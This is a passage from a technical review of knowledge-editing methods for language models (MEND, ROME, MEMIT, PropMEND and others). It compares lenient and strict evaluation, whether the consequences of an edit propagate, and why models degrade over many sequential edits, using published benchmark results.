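Six methods were tested on Llama-2-7b-chat, Mistral-7b and Llama-3-8b, with each edit made to a fresh copy of the model. The methods were MEND, ROME, MEMIT, GRACE, WISE and FT-M, a form of fine-tuning that trains on the whole answer. MEND was not run on Llama-3.

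On Llama-2, the six methods averaged 38.5% under the strict test, compared with about 96% in earlier reports. The gap came mainly from the stricter test rather than the new questions. Across all three models, the average on QAEdit was 95.6% under the lenient test and 38.9% under the strict one. Averages also fell on the older datasets, from 95.6% to 43.8% on zsRE and from 96.5% to 55.7% on CounterFact.

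The table gives the QAEdit results for the two models on which MEND was tested.

| Editor | Llama-2, lenient | Llama-2, strict | Mistral, lenient | Mistral, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 1.000 | 0.611 | 1.000 | 0.562 |
| WISE | 0.998 | 0.216 | 0.979 | 0.024 |
| GRACE | 0.983 | 0.012 | 0.991 | 0.018 |
| ROME | 0.955 | 0.585 | 0.845 | 0.555 |
| MEND | 0.942 | 0.333 | 0.903 | 0.544 |
| MEMIT | 0.929 | 0.552 | 0.850 | 0.563 |

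The methods rank differently under the stricter test. WISE and GRACE, which keep edits outside the original weights, fall from near the top to the bottom. On Llama-2, MEND scored slightly higher than MEMIT under the lenient test but 22 points lower under the stricter one.

On Mistral, MEND came within two points of the best method, and its strict score on zsRE edits, 0.719, was the highest of the six methods. Its drop on Llama-2 therefore doesn't show that edit training in general is the cause.

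These were all single edits. When Yang and colleagues made 1,000 QAEdit edits in sequence, average success under the strict test was 9.3%. Most of that came from FT-M, which averaged 40.5%. The other five methods averaged less than 3%, and MEND scored zero, as it also did at every batch size. Average success also fell sharply under the lenient test, to about 38%, so that test overstates a method's success most when there are few edits.

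### Changing one choice at a time

To separate the effects of the four choices, Yang and colleagues ran controlled experiments on Llama-3-8b with 3,000 QAEdit questions. Each row in the table below includes the changes from the rows above it.

| Setting | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient test | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.965 | 0.998 | 0.908 | 0.97 |
| Add an instruction | 0.937 | 0.930 | 0.907 | 0.412 | 0.838 | 0.80 |
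| Use free generation | 0.800 | 0.851 | 0.786 | 0.036 | 0.592 | 0.61 |
| Use a judge | 0.751 | 0.783 | 0.704 | 0.003 | 0.482 | 0.54 |
| Let the model decide when to stop | 0.528 | 0.556 | 0.529 | 0.000 | 0.108 | 0.34 |

Scoring by token match makes the least difference here, although it seems the most generous choice. The other three choices each lower the score by between 17 and 20 points on average.

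The size of each drop depends on the order of the changes. With the bare question as input, free generation lowers the average by only 4 points, which makes sense because most of the teacher-forced answers were already entirely right. Letting the model decide when to stop then lowers it by another 61 points. The instruction makes the edits harder to recall, but it also helps the model end its answer. When the model decides when to stop, FT-M, for example, scores 0.528 with the instruction and 0.202 without it.

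When edited models keep writing after they have answered, they often repeat themselves or add something false. One model, asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, wrote "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" over and over. Another, asked when April Fools' Day ends at noon, gave the right date and then said it ended on 2 April. Both outputs fail. The first contains no factual error, but the judge's instructions count a repeated answer as wrong.

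Some of this may come from an omission in the editing code. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, point out that earlier implementations left the end-of-sequence token, which marks where a text ends, off the new answers. Without it, an edit teaches the model to begin with "Andy Burnham" but not to stop there. They added the token for every method they tested, yet WISE still scored only 4.2% after 3,000 zsRE edits to Llama-3, so the omission can't explain all the failures.

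GRACE drops from 0.998 to 0.412 for a different reason. A short instruction before the question stops many queries from matching their stored edits. SERAC and RECIPE train their matching but could have the same problem. Neither study tested them. A service could avoid the problem by removing its own instructions before searching the store, but removing the rest of a conversation would be harder.

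Park and colleagues tested the effect of earlier conversation by placing a sentence before each test prompt. For example, if an edit makes Tim Cook an employee of Amazon, a remark about the iPhone may bring back the old answer. They made 1,000 edits to Llama-3 with MEMIT, and 90.9% succeeded with no preceding sentence. This fell to 72.7% when the sentence mentioned something closely related to the old answer, and to 46.4% when it named the old answer. Even free-generation tests can therefore overstate success if no text precedes the prompt.

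### When the more probable answer never appears

Park and colleagues compared CounterFact's usual probability test with a much stricter rule, which requires the model to write the new answer within 50 tokens and never mention the old one. The table shows their results for 1,000 edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. IKE is an editor that places the new fact and some examples in the prompt.

| Editor | Measure | Edited prompts | Rephrasings | Neighbouring facts |
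|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEND | Probability | 51.5% | 49.3% | 50.1% |
| MEND | Generated text | 1.8% | 0.7% | 1.3% |
| IKE | Probability | 68.8% | 72.5% | 80.3% |
| IKE | Generated text | 0.4% | 0.3% | 37.7% |

The probability test compares only two answers, so guessing would score about 50%, and MEND's 51.5% does not show that half of its edits worked. An intact model usually prefers the old answer, as unedited GPT-J did, so the score does not mean that MEND left the model unchanged either.

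The most likely explanation is that the edits destroyed the model's knowledge. On neighbouring facts, which should have stayed the same, the share of generated answers that were correct fell from 48.1% before editing to 1.3% afterwards. The test may also have used a poor implementation of MEND, since Yang and colleagues considered the method incompatible with Llama-3. In either case, the edits looked partly successful by the probability score even though they had ruined the model.

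RLEdit's CounterFact results use the same kind of measure, so they say little about how often the model would write the new answer.

### RLEdit and UltraEdit under free generation

Lenient tests produced the most impressive results for edit-trained methods, including MEND's single-edit scores above 0.9 in the QAEdit study and RLEdit's 91% after 20,000 zsRE edits. Yang, Tang and colleagues retested RLEdit and UltraEdit with free generation and a judge, using 3,000 edits from each of three datasets. They also tested the locate-and-edit method AlphaEdit and their own fine-tuning method, LocFT-BF. Each cell gives reliability, then generality, as percentages.

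| Dataset and base model | RLEdit | UltraEdit | AlphaEdit | LocFT-BF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zsRE, Llama-3-8B | 66.7 / 59.4 | 34.9 / 22.7 | 64.5 / 40.6 | 99.0 / 75.8 |
| zsRE, Mistral-7B | 26.1 / 19.5 | 40.4 / 23.4 | 3.3 / 3.0 | 98.9 / 49.6 |
| zsRE, Qwen2.5-7B | 54.6 / 47.6 | 40.1 / 19.8 | 2.7 / 2.3 | 98.9 / 74.4 |
| CounterFact, Llama-3-8B | 65.3 / 33.2 | 68.3 / 31.2 | 94.3 / 39.9 | 99.7 / 33.2 |
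| CounterFact, Mistral-7B | 36.3 / 17.1 | 57.6 / 22.6 | 6.7 / 6.7 | 99.7 / 39.5 |
| CounterFact, Qwen2.5-7B | 44.3 / 18.9 | 41.3 / 15.3 | 32.2 / 18.1 | 99.7 / 11.8 |
| WikiBigEdit, Llama-3-8B | 71.1 / 63.3 | 72.7 / 65.4 | 64.7 / 51.2 | 98.9 / 73.8 |
| WikiBigEdit, Mistral-7B | 60.8 / 46.5 | 33.9 / 27.0 | 3.4 / 3.6 | 98.9 / 75.0 |
| WikiBigEdit, Qwen2.5-7B | 66.4 / 58.5 | 74.2 / 59.2 | 4.8 / 3.7 | 99.4 / 53.3 |

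RLEdit still works in many of these tests, unlike MEND, but its scores are far below those from lenient tests with many more edits. On Llama-3's zsRE edits, RLEdit and UltraEdit scored within one point of each other under the lenient test. Under the strict test, RLEdit leads by 32 points on edited questions and 37 on rephrasings, so its trained network may contribute more than the lenient scores suggested. However, UltraEdit has the higher reliability in five of the nine rows, and the average over all nine is 54.6% for RLEdit and 51.5% for UltraEdit.

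LocFT-BF's scores show that an editor can pass the strict test on edited questions nearly every time. But the comparison with the other methods isn't quite fair, because they apply edits in sequence, while LocFT-BF goes through the full set repeatedly and can reinforce any edits that have started to weaken.

Yang, Tang and colleagues then continued to 100,000 zsRE edits, and the models' general ability declined sharply after 20,000 with both RLEdit and UltraEdit. Ma and colleagues found that both editors largely preserved general ability up to 30,000 edits, but they measured it with five language-understanding tasks from the GLUE benchmark. Yang, Tang and colleagues' test included mathematics, translation and open questions, which are probably easier to disrupt.

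*CrispEdit* (2026), a later comparison, reports even lower scores for UltraEdit. After 3,000 edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, reliability was between 18.1% and 59.2% on three datasets, compared with 34.9% to 72.7% for the same model in the table above. The scores differ even though both studies use the strict approach from the QAEdit work.

No published work appears to have retested RECIPE under free generation, so its reliability of about 94% after 10,000 zsRE edits can't be compared with RLEdit's 66.7%. A full retest would also need questions outside the scope of any edit, which some benchmarks lack.

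The best methods can stay the same when scoring switches from teacher forcing to free generation. Jung, Son and Lim (2026), in *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization*, scored the same edited models both ways after a long sequence of edits to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On edits from MQuAKE, free generation lowered AlphaEdit's reliability from 0.912 to 0.604, WISE's from 0.479 to 0.193 and GRACE's from 0.310 to 0.035. AlphaEdit and WISE stayed second and third, behind the study's own method, but GRACE fell below a refined version of ROME that it had easily beaten under teacher forcing. The study compared no hypernetworks, so it doesn't show whether MEND or RLEdit would keep its rank.

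### What strict tests get wrong

A strict test can also reject a good answer. Park and colleagues reject any output that mentions the old answer, even harmlessly. One edit changed Guillaume Durand's position from bishop to pope. The model called him pope, but the edit counted as a failure because the model also described the pope, correctly, as the bishop of Rome. Another edit changed Jalil Lespert's mother tongue from French to Dutch. It failed because the model, after answering Dutch, added that he had a good understanding of French. The same rule would reject "Andy Burnham, who succeeded Keir Starmer" as an answer to a question about the current prime minister.

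The rule does catch real failures. After an edit changed Melilla's continent from Africa to Europe, the model's output placed the city in Europe and then described it as the northernmost city in Africa. A simple text search can't distinguish this contradiction from a harmless mention of the old answer.

Searching only for the new answer has the opposite problem. Pohl, Ploner and Akbik (2025), in *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors*, checked such matches by hand and found that they tended to include false positives. This may explain why a few scores in Jung and colleagues' study rose under free generation. A text search can find the answer anywhere in a long output, while teacher forcing requires each token in the right position.

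Exact matching can also reject a correct answer because it uses a synonym or a different format. A judge model avoids that problem, but *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) notes that judges are expensive and very sensitive to the wording of their instructions. It adds that most editing datasets have answers of fewer than five tokens, while the judged output can run to 512 tokens. The judge may then be scoring the extra text more than the edit. Yang and colleagues found that their judge matched human judgments better than exact matching did, but its rule against repeated answers still mixes whether the model has learned the fact with whether it can stop generating.

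A judge can also score answers on a scale instead of only passing or failing them. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) has a judge explain its reasoning and then score each answer from 0 to 5, choosing the lower score when in doubt. An answer that begins with the edited fact but goes off topic before finishing the reasoning can get 3, while one that withdraws the new fact and returns to the old one gets 0. The study also compares the judge's scores with human ratings. Such a scale could distinguish an edit that the model states badly from one that had no effect.

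Even reasonable tests can favour particular editors. Pohl and colleagues found that multiple-choice scoring on CounterFact seemed to favour MEMIT. With fewer edits and free generation, editors that put the new fact in the prompt did better. Pohl and colleagues consider exact matching of generated text perhaps the most valid test in principle, because people use these models to write text, but they think a judge may sometimes be better.

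Token-level scores are still useful because they take little compute, are repeatable, and can detect a partial change that a pass-or-fail test would miss. For example, if the score on an early edit falls from 100% to 67% as later edits are made, those edits are starting to undo it. Token-level scores also work well for comparing two versions of the same editor, as long as the unedited model's score is reported too. However, they don't measure the share of edits that would work for someone using the model.

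Evaluations that use free generation and a good judge usually test one output for each wording, which may hide how fragile an edit is. *Diagnosing Hidden Instabilities in Model Editing via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) varied the wording and measured how uncertain the models became. A single edit made the models less certain with every type of weight-changing editor it tested, even when existing benchmarks would count the edit as stable.

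## Whether the consequences of an edit follow

A test with free generation and a good judge can show that a model states an edited fact in its own words, but not that the model uses the fact elsewhere. In 2023, Lionel Messi moved from Paris Saint-Germain (PSG) to Inter Miami. A model edited to name the new club might still place him in the French league, because no rephrasing of the edit involves a league.

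Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, call these further changes ripple effects. Their benchmark, RippleEdits, has six kinds of question. The table illustrates them with the Messi edit and adds three questions that the edit leaves open.

| Question | Kind in RippleEdits | Right answer after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Does Inter Miami's squad include Messi? | Logical generalisation | Yes |
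| Which league does Messi play in? | Compositionality I (a fact about the new answer) | Major League Soccer |
| Which club does the best player of the 2022 World Cup play for? | Compositionality II (another route to the subject) | Inter Miami |
| Which club does Lionel Andrés Messi play for? | Subject aliasing | Inter Miami |
| Which national team has Messi played for? | Preservation (other answers to the same relation) | Argentina |
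| Where was Messi born? | Relation specificity | Rosario |
| Which country does Messi live in? | – | Undetermined |
| What is Messi's shirt number? | – | Undetermined |
| Did Messi ever play for PSG? | – | Undetermined |

Cohen and colleagues list Messi's country of residence among the facts the edit might change. He probably did move, but the edit doesn't strictly imply it. The answer to the last question depends on why someone made the edit. PSG stays in his career history if the edit reports a transfer, but should be removed if it corrects a mistake. The text of the edit, "Messi plays for Inter Miami", is the same in both cases.

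RippleEdits uses rules to decide which facts should change after an edit. For each of 54 relations, such as "mother", Cohen and colleagues listed by hand the relations that depend on it, wrote rules for the new answers, and treated everything else as unchanged. They say it is unclear how to automate this for facts further from the edit.

### Two tests of propagation

RippleEdits contains nearly 5,000 edits based on Wikidata, a public database of facts, with about 19 to 27 questions per edit. Each question is at most two steps from the edit. Cohen and colleagues scored only successful edits, and only questions where the model already knew the other facts needed. A wrong answer therefore points to a failure to combine facts, or to damage from the edit, rather than a gap in the model's knowledge. The table shows percentage accuracy on GPT-2 XL.

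| Editor | Logical generalisation | Compositionality I | Compositionality II | Relation specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEND | 39.1 | 17.0 | 13.6 | 34.4 |
| ROME | 26.5 | 37.9 | 37.7 | 37.6 |
| MEMIT | 29.0 | 35.3 | 39.1 | 39.1 |

MEND did best on logical generalisation but much worse than the others on two-step questions. The results in the last column are just as worrying, because the model had answered those questions correctly before the edit, and the edit should not have changed its answers.

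Cohen and colleagues tested a much simpler method, which put "Imagine that", followed by the new fact, before each question without changing the model's weights. Averaged over the benchmark, it scored more than 10 points higher than ROME on GPT-NeoX and 29 points higher on LLaMA.

*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tests longer chains of two to four facts. In one example, the first edit makes James Watt the creator of *WALL-E* and the second moves the headquarters of the University of Glasgow to Beijing. The question is where the employer of *WALL-E*'s creator has its headquarters. The edits change the correct answer from Emeryville, the home of Pixar, to Beijing. The model has to supply the middle fact, that Watt worked for the University of Glasgow, from its own knowledge.

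MQuAKE-CF uses invented edits like these, and MQuAKE-T uses real changes between 2021 and 2023. Each question has three wordings, and the model gets full credit if it answers any of them correctly. The table gives percentages for GPT-J, with only one question's edits applied at a time. "With steps" means the prompt encouraged the model to write out its reasoning. The unedited model is scored on the old answers.

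| Editor | CF: edits recalled | CF: multi-step | CF: with steps | T: edits recalled | T: multi-step | T: with steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | – | 40.5 | 39.5 | – | 34.3 | 46.8 |
| MEND | 73.2 | 8.0 | 11.7 | 99.0 | 16.0 | 38.2 |
| ROME | 88.3 | 7.4 | 19.9 | 100.0 | 0.3 | 11.3 |
| MEMIT | 96.2 | 7.0 | 11.8 | 100.0 | 0.3 | 4.8 |

All three editors recall most of the edits but fail nearly all of the multi-step questions, so the problem isn't specific to edit training. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) examines the problem in ROME, testing questions that use the edited fact in the first step separately from those that use it in the second. MEND is well ahead on MQuAKE-T, and Zhong and colleagues suspect that this is because it is particularly good at editing certain relations, such as who is head of state.

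Accuracy falls as the number of edits grows. When Zhong and colleagues made the edits for all 1,868 MQuAKE-T questions at once, MEND's score with written steps fell from 38.2% to 4.6%. Their own method, MeLLo, needs no edit training. It stores the edits as text, has the model split the question into steps, and checks each intermediate answer against the most similar stored edit. With all the edits stored, MeLLo scored 30.7% with GPT-J and 85.5% with the much stronger GPT-3.5.

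### What MEND's training leaves out

MEND's training loss covers only a rephrasing of the edited question and an unrelated question. An editor can therefore score perfectly on it even if the model still says Messi plays in the French league after an edit changes his club. SERAC's training examples included questions whose answers follow from the edit, and SERAC learned to answer many of them.

In *PropMEND*, Liu, Durrett and Choi apply the same idea to weight changes. They keep MEND's editor network and its penalty for changing unrelated answers, but they alter both loops of its training. In the inner loop, which makes the trial edit, MEND takes the gradient of $-\log p_\theta(y_e \mid x_e)$, the loss on the answer to a question. PropMEND uses the loss on every token of a plain statement $f$:

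$$-\log p_\theta(f).$$

The statement might be that Keir Starmer was elected prime minister of the UK. In the outer loop, PropMEND replaces MEND's rephrasing with $P$ questions $q_i$ that follow from the statement, with answers $a_i$:

$$L_{\text{e}} = -\frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P}\log p_{\theta_\phi}(a_i \mid q_i).$$

One question is what year the prime minister of the UK was born. The statement does not include the answer, 1962. The loss is low only if the edited model connects "prime minister of the UK" with the information it already has about Starmer.

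PropMEND also edits lower layers than MEND, which changes the last three. In one comparison, editing five upper-middle layers gave 56.7% accuracy on multi-step questions, while editing the top five gave 41.2%. This is probably because the model must first find the new prime minister and then look up the birth year. If the name emerges only in the last layers, few layers remain for the second step.

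### PropMEND on RippleEdits

Liu, Durrett and Choi trained PropMEND on 3,686 RippleEdits edits and tested it on 500 others, using a one-billion-parameter Llama model. Because a model can answer almost a third of the test questions by copying the right answer from the edit, they scored those questions separately. The model generated its answers freely, and a judge model marked them. The table gives the percentage correct.

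| Method | Affected facts, answer in the edit | Affected facts, answer not in the edit | Unaffected facts, answer not in the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 11.6 | 9.2 | 27.7 |
| New fact placed in the prompt | 36.7 | 22.4 | 28.7 |
| Further training on the fact | 76.0 | 7.8 | 16.0 |
| MEMIT | 17.0 | 12.7 | 24.5 |
| MEND | 64.5 | 8.2 | 23.6 |
| PropMEND | 75.7 | 22.4 | 35.4 |

MEND scores well in the first column but slightly below the unedited model in the second. Training MEND on RippleEdits edits, with rephrasings, and moving it to PropMEND's upper-middle layers left its second-column score at 8.2%. In that column, PropMEND more than doubles the unedited model's score and ties with placing the fact in the prompt.

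PropMEND also raised accuracy from 27.7% to 35.4% on questions whose answers don't depend on the edits, so propagation can't explain that gain. The trained network has probably made the model better at RippleEdits questions in general, which may also explain part of the rise from 9.2% to 22.4%.

Even 22.4% is low, but many RippleEdits questions are about obscure people and places. A model that has no information about Starmer's siblings can't correctly name the prime minister's siblings, however well the edit propagates.

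### Unfamiliar entities and relations

To remove this problem, Liu, Durrett and Choi built Controlled RippleEdit around 189 well-known entities and 38 relations. Each edit is a short story about an invented person or company. In one, Adam Jacobson was born in the United States, spent most of his adult life in South Korea, and retired to China. One question is what currency is used in the country where he was born. The training set has 4,000 stories, and separate test sets use entities, relations or both that never occur in training. The table gives accuracy on the multi-step questions for Qwen-2.5-1.5B.

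| Test set | Unedited | MEND | MEMIT | Fact in the prompt | PropMEND | Larger PropMEND |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar entities and relations | 8.0 | 12.3 | 16.0 | 63.1 | 64.0 | 98.5 |
| New entities | 6.8 | 9.9 | 16.1 | 59.4 | 34.7 | 42.2 |
| New relations | 10.5 | 11.1 | 13.9 | 58.6 | 33.3 | 42.9 |
| New entities and relations | 9.1 | 10.9 | 9.6 | 51.9 | 17.7 | 17.8 |

The choice of training questions accounts for most of the gain over MEND. When Liu, Durrett and Choi put rephrasings back into the outer loop of the version that edits five layers, accuracy on familiar material fell from 56.7% to 10.6%, about the same as MEND's.

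But PropMEND's accuracy nearly halves when only the entities are new. The base model already knows these entities well, correctly answering 89.9% of direct questions about them, such as what a country's currency is. An editor that had learned a general way of connecting new facts to old ones should lose much less accuracy. PropMEND has probably learned some connections specific to its training entities, and perhaps even some of the answers. Consistent with this, its edits slightly raised accuracy on direct questions about familiar entities but lowered it to 83.0% for new ones.

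The larger version has about 21 times as many parameters in its editor network and 7.5 times as much training data. At 3.4 billion parameters, it is more than twice the size of the model it edits. It answers almost all the familiar questions correctly and gains eight to ten points when either the entities or the relations are new, but only 0.1 points when both are new. *Scaling Laws for HyperNetwork-Based Knowledge Injection in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that hypernetworks that generate an adapter from a large body of facts do better on unseen entities and relations at larger scales.

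Limited coverage of relations is therefore a serious limit for real use. Controlled RippleEdit has 38 relations and RippleEdits has 54, while Wikidata has thousands, and an edit can have consequences through any of them. Rephrasings are much easier to handle because they relate to their edits in much the same way whether the edit is about the UK PM or Messi's club, whereas the consequences of changing a person's employer have little in common with those of changing who their mother is.

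Liu, Durrett and Choi tested PropMEND on one edit at a time. They suggest training it with several updates in the inner loop, but did not try this. PropMEND uses the same editor network as MEND and, like MEND, trains it on trial edits to the original model, so it has no obvious protection against MEND's collapse over many edits. The tests also covered only short answers, and in a preliminary study PropMEND tended to make longer ones worse.

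### Retrieval on the same edits

Singh compared several methods on the same 100 edits from RippleEdits, using free generation. Retrieval-augmented generation, which puts the text of the edit in the prompt, had the best overall score on both models. Each cell below gives the overall score, then the score for consequences that should follow, then the score for facts that should stay the same.

| Method | GPT-J | Qwen2.5-7B |
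|---|---|---|
| Retrieval-augmented generation | 0.396 / 0.457 / 0.276 | 0.438 / 0.453 / 0.408 |
| WISE | 0.343 / 0.477 / 0.073 | 0.142 / 0.051 / 0.325 |
| INLAY | 0.225 / 0.313 / 0.051 | 0.287 / 0.346 / 0.170 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.141 / 0.170 / 0.082 | 0.168 / 0.206 / 0.093 |
| ROME | 0.131 / 0.166 / 0.063 | 0.145 / 0.165 / 0.107 |
| Unedited model | 0.074 / 0.026 / 0.170 | 0.152 / 0.043 / 0.372 |

WISE propagates edits slightly better than retrieval does on GPT-J, but it changes most of the facts that should stay the same. On Qwen, WISE and ROME have lower overall scores than the unedited model.

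The comparison doesn't include MEND, SERAC or PropMEND, so it can't show that retrieval beats an editor trained for propagation. Singh also tested every method except WISE on one edit at a time, so the retrieval system didn't have to find the right edit in a large store. The result mainly reflects how well a model uses a fact once it is in the prompt. It agrees on that point with Cohen and colleagues, and with PropMEND's results on unfamiliar material, where putting the fact in the prompt worked much better than the other methods.

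### Does one edit determine its consequences?

In October 2026, Ye, Yang and colleagues argued in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* that editors face a more basic obstacle, because an edit's loss involves only the text of the edit. Two models could both name Inter Miami as Messi's club while one puts him in Major League Soccer and the other in Ligue 1. Both would have the same loss on the edit, so minimising it can't favour the right one. The choice between them depends on inductive bias, meaning the tendencies of the original weights and of the editing method.

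A hypernetwork could in principle learn a better bias, but Ye and colleagues doubt that this is practical. They think it would need many well-edited models as training examples, and nobody knows how to produce those. They add that work on hypernetworks has focused on locality and has not tried to improve generalisation, but they do not cite PropMEND, which had tried to do so in 2025.

The mathematics is right, but it doesn't show that trained editors must miss an edit's consequences. It applies equally to rephrasings, which don't appear in the edit either, and trained editors handle many of those well. The edit training set may teach an editor to infer a consequence that the edit's own loss doesn't determine. PropMEND's improvement from 10.6% to 56.7% came from changing the training questions, with the same base model and edited layers. However, no training can recover information that the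 edit doesn't imply, such as Messi's shirt number.

MEND and PropMEND do not need examples of well-edited models, because both test their own trial edits on questions with right answers. The claim that they need such examples is therefore wrong as stated, but they do need questions that cover the kinds of consequence that will matter later. PropMEND's 17.7% on new entities and relations suggests that covering a few dozen relations is not enough.

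Ye and colleagues also propose letting the model reason to get around the problem. They made single edits to four chat models and asked multi-step questions in the normal chat format, without telling the models to think step by step. A judge scored each answer on whether it used the new fact correctly. The table shows the average scores, rescaled from 0 to 100.

| Base model | Unedited | MEND | ROME | MEMIT |
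|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-0.5B | 8.4 | 25.2 | 49.6 | 47.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.4 | 9.6 | 55.0 | 52.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 5.0 | 21.6 | 64.6 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6.4 | 43.0 | 65.8 | 60.8 |

ROME and MEMIT do far better here than their MQuAKE results suggest. When Qwen3.5 answered correctly after ROME edits, it worked through the steps in order 81.3% of the time. For example, after an edit that moved a German railway station to Switzerland, Qwen3.5 first placed the station in Switzerland and then listed the Swiss official languages. Once the model has written "Switzerland", it only has to recall an unedited fact, and it can use all its layers to do so.

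MEND benefits much less. On Llama-3.1 it passed a lenient test on 77.6% of rephrasings, compared with 99.2% for ROME, so the new fact is less likely to come up when the model needs it. MEND's edits also spread to the wrong subjects. When asked the edited question about a different subject, the Llama model preferred the edited answer to the right one in 60.1% of cases, compared with 15.5% after ROME edits. Such an error at any step would spoil the chain.

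If a model reasons in steps, its editor no longer has to learn every consequence of an edit in advance. It has to make the edited fact available in whatever wording the model uses partway through an answer, without changing the other facts in the chain. MEND's original loss trains the editor to do something similar, but on short questions rather than partial chains of reasoning.

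## Will these limits hold back later editors?

Edit-trained editors struggle with long sequences of edits, strict tests and the consequences of an edit. The argument that these limits will also hold back later systems has four premises:

1. Edit-trained editors break down after large numbers of edits, or need costly additions to avoid this.
2. Later designs share the causes.
3. Real uses need that many edits, and need them to be highly reliable.
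4. No other method meets the need.

The argument needs all four premises. If later designs avoid the causes, if few people need so many edits, or if retrieval or ordinary training works well enough instead, the failures of MEND and its relatives are weak evidence about what comes next.

### Breakdown and its price

MEND fits the claim about breakdown well, and so does MALMEN when its batches arrive in sequence. RLEdit and RECIPE fit it less well, since both still worked after 10,000 edits or more. But RLEdit did much worse with free generation, and RECIPE has not yet been tested that way.

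The training that keeps these two editors working takes a few days at most. Data may be the bigger obstacle, because in its tests RLEdit was given one extra training example for every edit it would later make. The premise is therefore true of MEND and MALMEN, but RLEdit's main problem is mediocre reliability.

### Which causes are general

| Cause of failure | Editors affected | Remedies so far |
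|---|---|---|
| Adding up changes computed separately | MEND | One joint solution, as in MALMEN and MEMIT |
| Training only on the unedited model | MEND, MALMEN | Training on sequences (RLEdit) or no edit training (UltraEdit) |
| Overlap between the vectors for different facts | All editors of shared weights | Smaller changes in less related directions |
| Wrong scope decisions | SERAC, RECIPE and other editors with a store | Better routers |
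| Training questions that leave out an edit's consequences | MEND, RLEdit, RECIPE | More varied questions (PropMEND) or step-by-step reasoning |

Later editors no longer add up separate changes or train only on the unedited model. Overlap and wrong scope decisions are harder to avoid because neither comes from edit training.

RRDA, a 2026 editor by Zhang and Huang, still has to decide whether an edit applies to a question. On ZsRE, placing the text of the retrieved edit in the prompt raised overall accuracy from 43.8% to 84.1%. Adding RRDA's trained weights raised it to 89.5%, but the weights without the text reached only 49.0%. Most of the benefit therefore depended on retrieving the right edit. In a stress test with misleading wording and questions about other facts about the same subject, a router that matched subject names made the right decision 79% of the time, and a small trained network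 did so about 99% of the time.

Locate-and-edit methods also break down, so edit training can't be the only cause. Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs* that ROME and MEMIT collapsed within a few hundred successive edits. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the same problem in a somewhat larger model, Llama-2-13B, where ROME's reliability was 57.4% for single edits and 0.5% for sequential ones.

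### Overlapping facts

*Knowledge in Superposition* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) traces these collapses to overlap between facts. A layer with three neurons can give each of three facts its own direction, at right angles to the others. To represent six facts, it has to use directions that are only roughly at right angles. Researchers call this superposition, and because of it, a change aimed at one fact also affects others.

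The effect follows from ROME's formula. Let $k_i$ be the key for edit $i$, $v_i$ its new value and $W_{i-1}$ the weights just before the edit. The edit has to move the layer's output by $\delta_i = v_i - W_{i-1}k_i$. After $n$ edits, the output for another fact, with key $k$, has shifted by

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i\,\delta_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{k_i^{T}C^{-1}k}{k_i^{T}C^{-1}k_i}.$$

The number $p_i$ measures the overlap between the two facts. At 0, the edit does not move the other fact's output, and at 1, it moves that output as far as it moves the edited fact's output. If the other fact was itself edited earlier, only later edits interfere with it, so the oldest edits are subject to the most interference.

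Hu and colleagues calculated the overlaps between 128 facts in every layer of eleven models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama-2-13B. Most overlaps were close to zero, but every layer had some that were not. The largest often involved related subjects. In GPT-J's first layer, the overlap between the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky was 1.00, so an edit there that changed Mayakovsky's native language to French would also change Bukovsky's. Windows 8.1 and Mac OS X 10.1 also had an overlap of 1.00, although different companies make them.

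They conclude that superposition is the fundamental reason lifelong editing fails. The derivation supports only the weaker claim that editing can't be perfectly harmless while facts overlap. A model can tolerate small shifts in its internal vectors, and how fast these shifts build up depends on their directions.

Suppose every overlap has a size of 0.01 and all the edits are equally large. If every shift points the same way, 10,000 edits move an unrelated output 100 times as far as one edit moves its own target. If the directions are unrelated, the typical total shift is $0.01 \times \sqrt{10{,}000} = 1$, about the size of one edit. Hu and colleagues expect interference to grow in proportion to the number of edits, but they also found that overlaps average about zero, which suggests slower growth. UltraEdit and StableEdit probably keep working through so many edits partly because their normalisation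 keeps the weight changes nearly perpendicular.

Hu and colleagues derived their result only for locate-and-edit methods, but similar algebra applies to MEND. Its edits also shift other outputs by an overlap multiplied by a correction. Every editor that writes to shared weights has this problem. The matrix that MEMOIR extends in Llama-3-8B has 14,336 columns, so it has room for at most 14,336 keys at right angles to one another, and half a million edits to it would have to overlap.

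### Restraining the weight changes

*Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, by Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025), attributes model degradation to two causes that are easier to fix than overlap. The first is overfitting. Llama-3-8B assigned the right answer an average probability of 0.49 for facts it had learned in training, but 0.99 for facts edited with EMMET, a batch version of ROME.

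The other is growth of the edited weights. Over 10,000 edits, MEMIT made the edited matrices more than ten times as large, and AlphaEdit doubled their size. Larger weights produce larger output vectors, which outweigh the contributions of other layers. After the MEMIT edits, the few edited layers accounted for 85% of the combined length of the output vectors from all the model's modules.

Their method, ENCORE, stops searching for a new value as soon as the new answer becomes the most probable one in every context used for the search. It also penalises distance from the original weights. In the notation used earlier for MEMIT, the weight change becomes

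$$\Delta = R K_1^{T}\,(C_0 + K_1K_1^{T} + \lambda I)^{-1}.$$

This is MEMIT's formula with the same penalty term, $\lambda I$, that MALMEN uses. The table shows the results of 10,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B, made in batches of 100.

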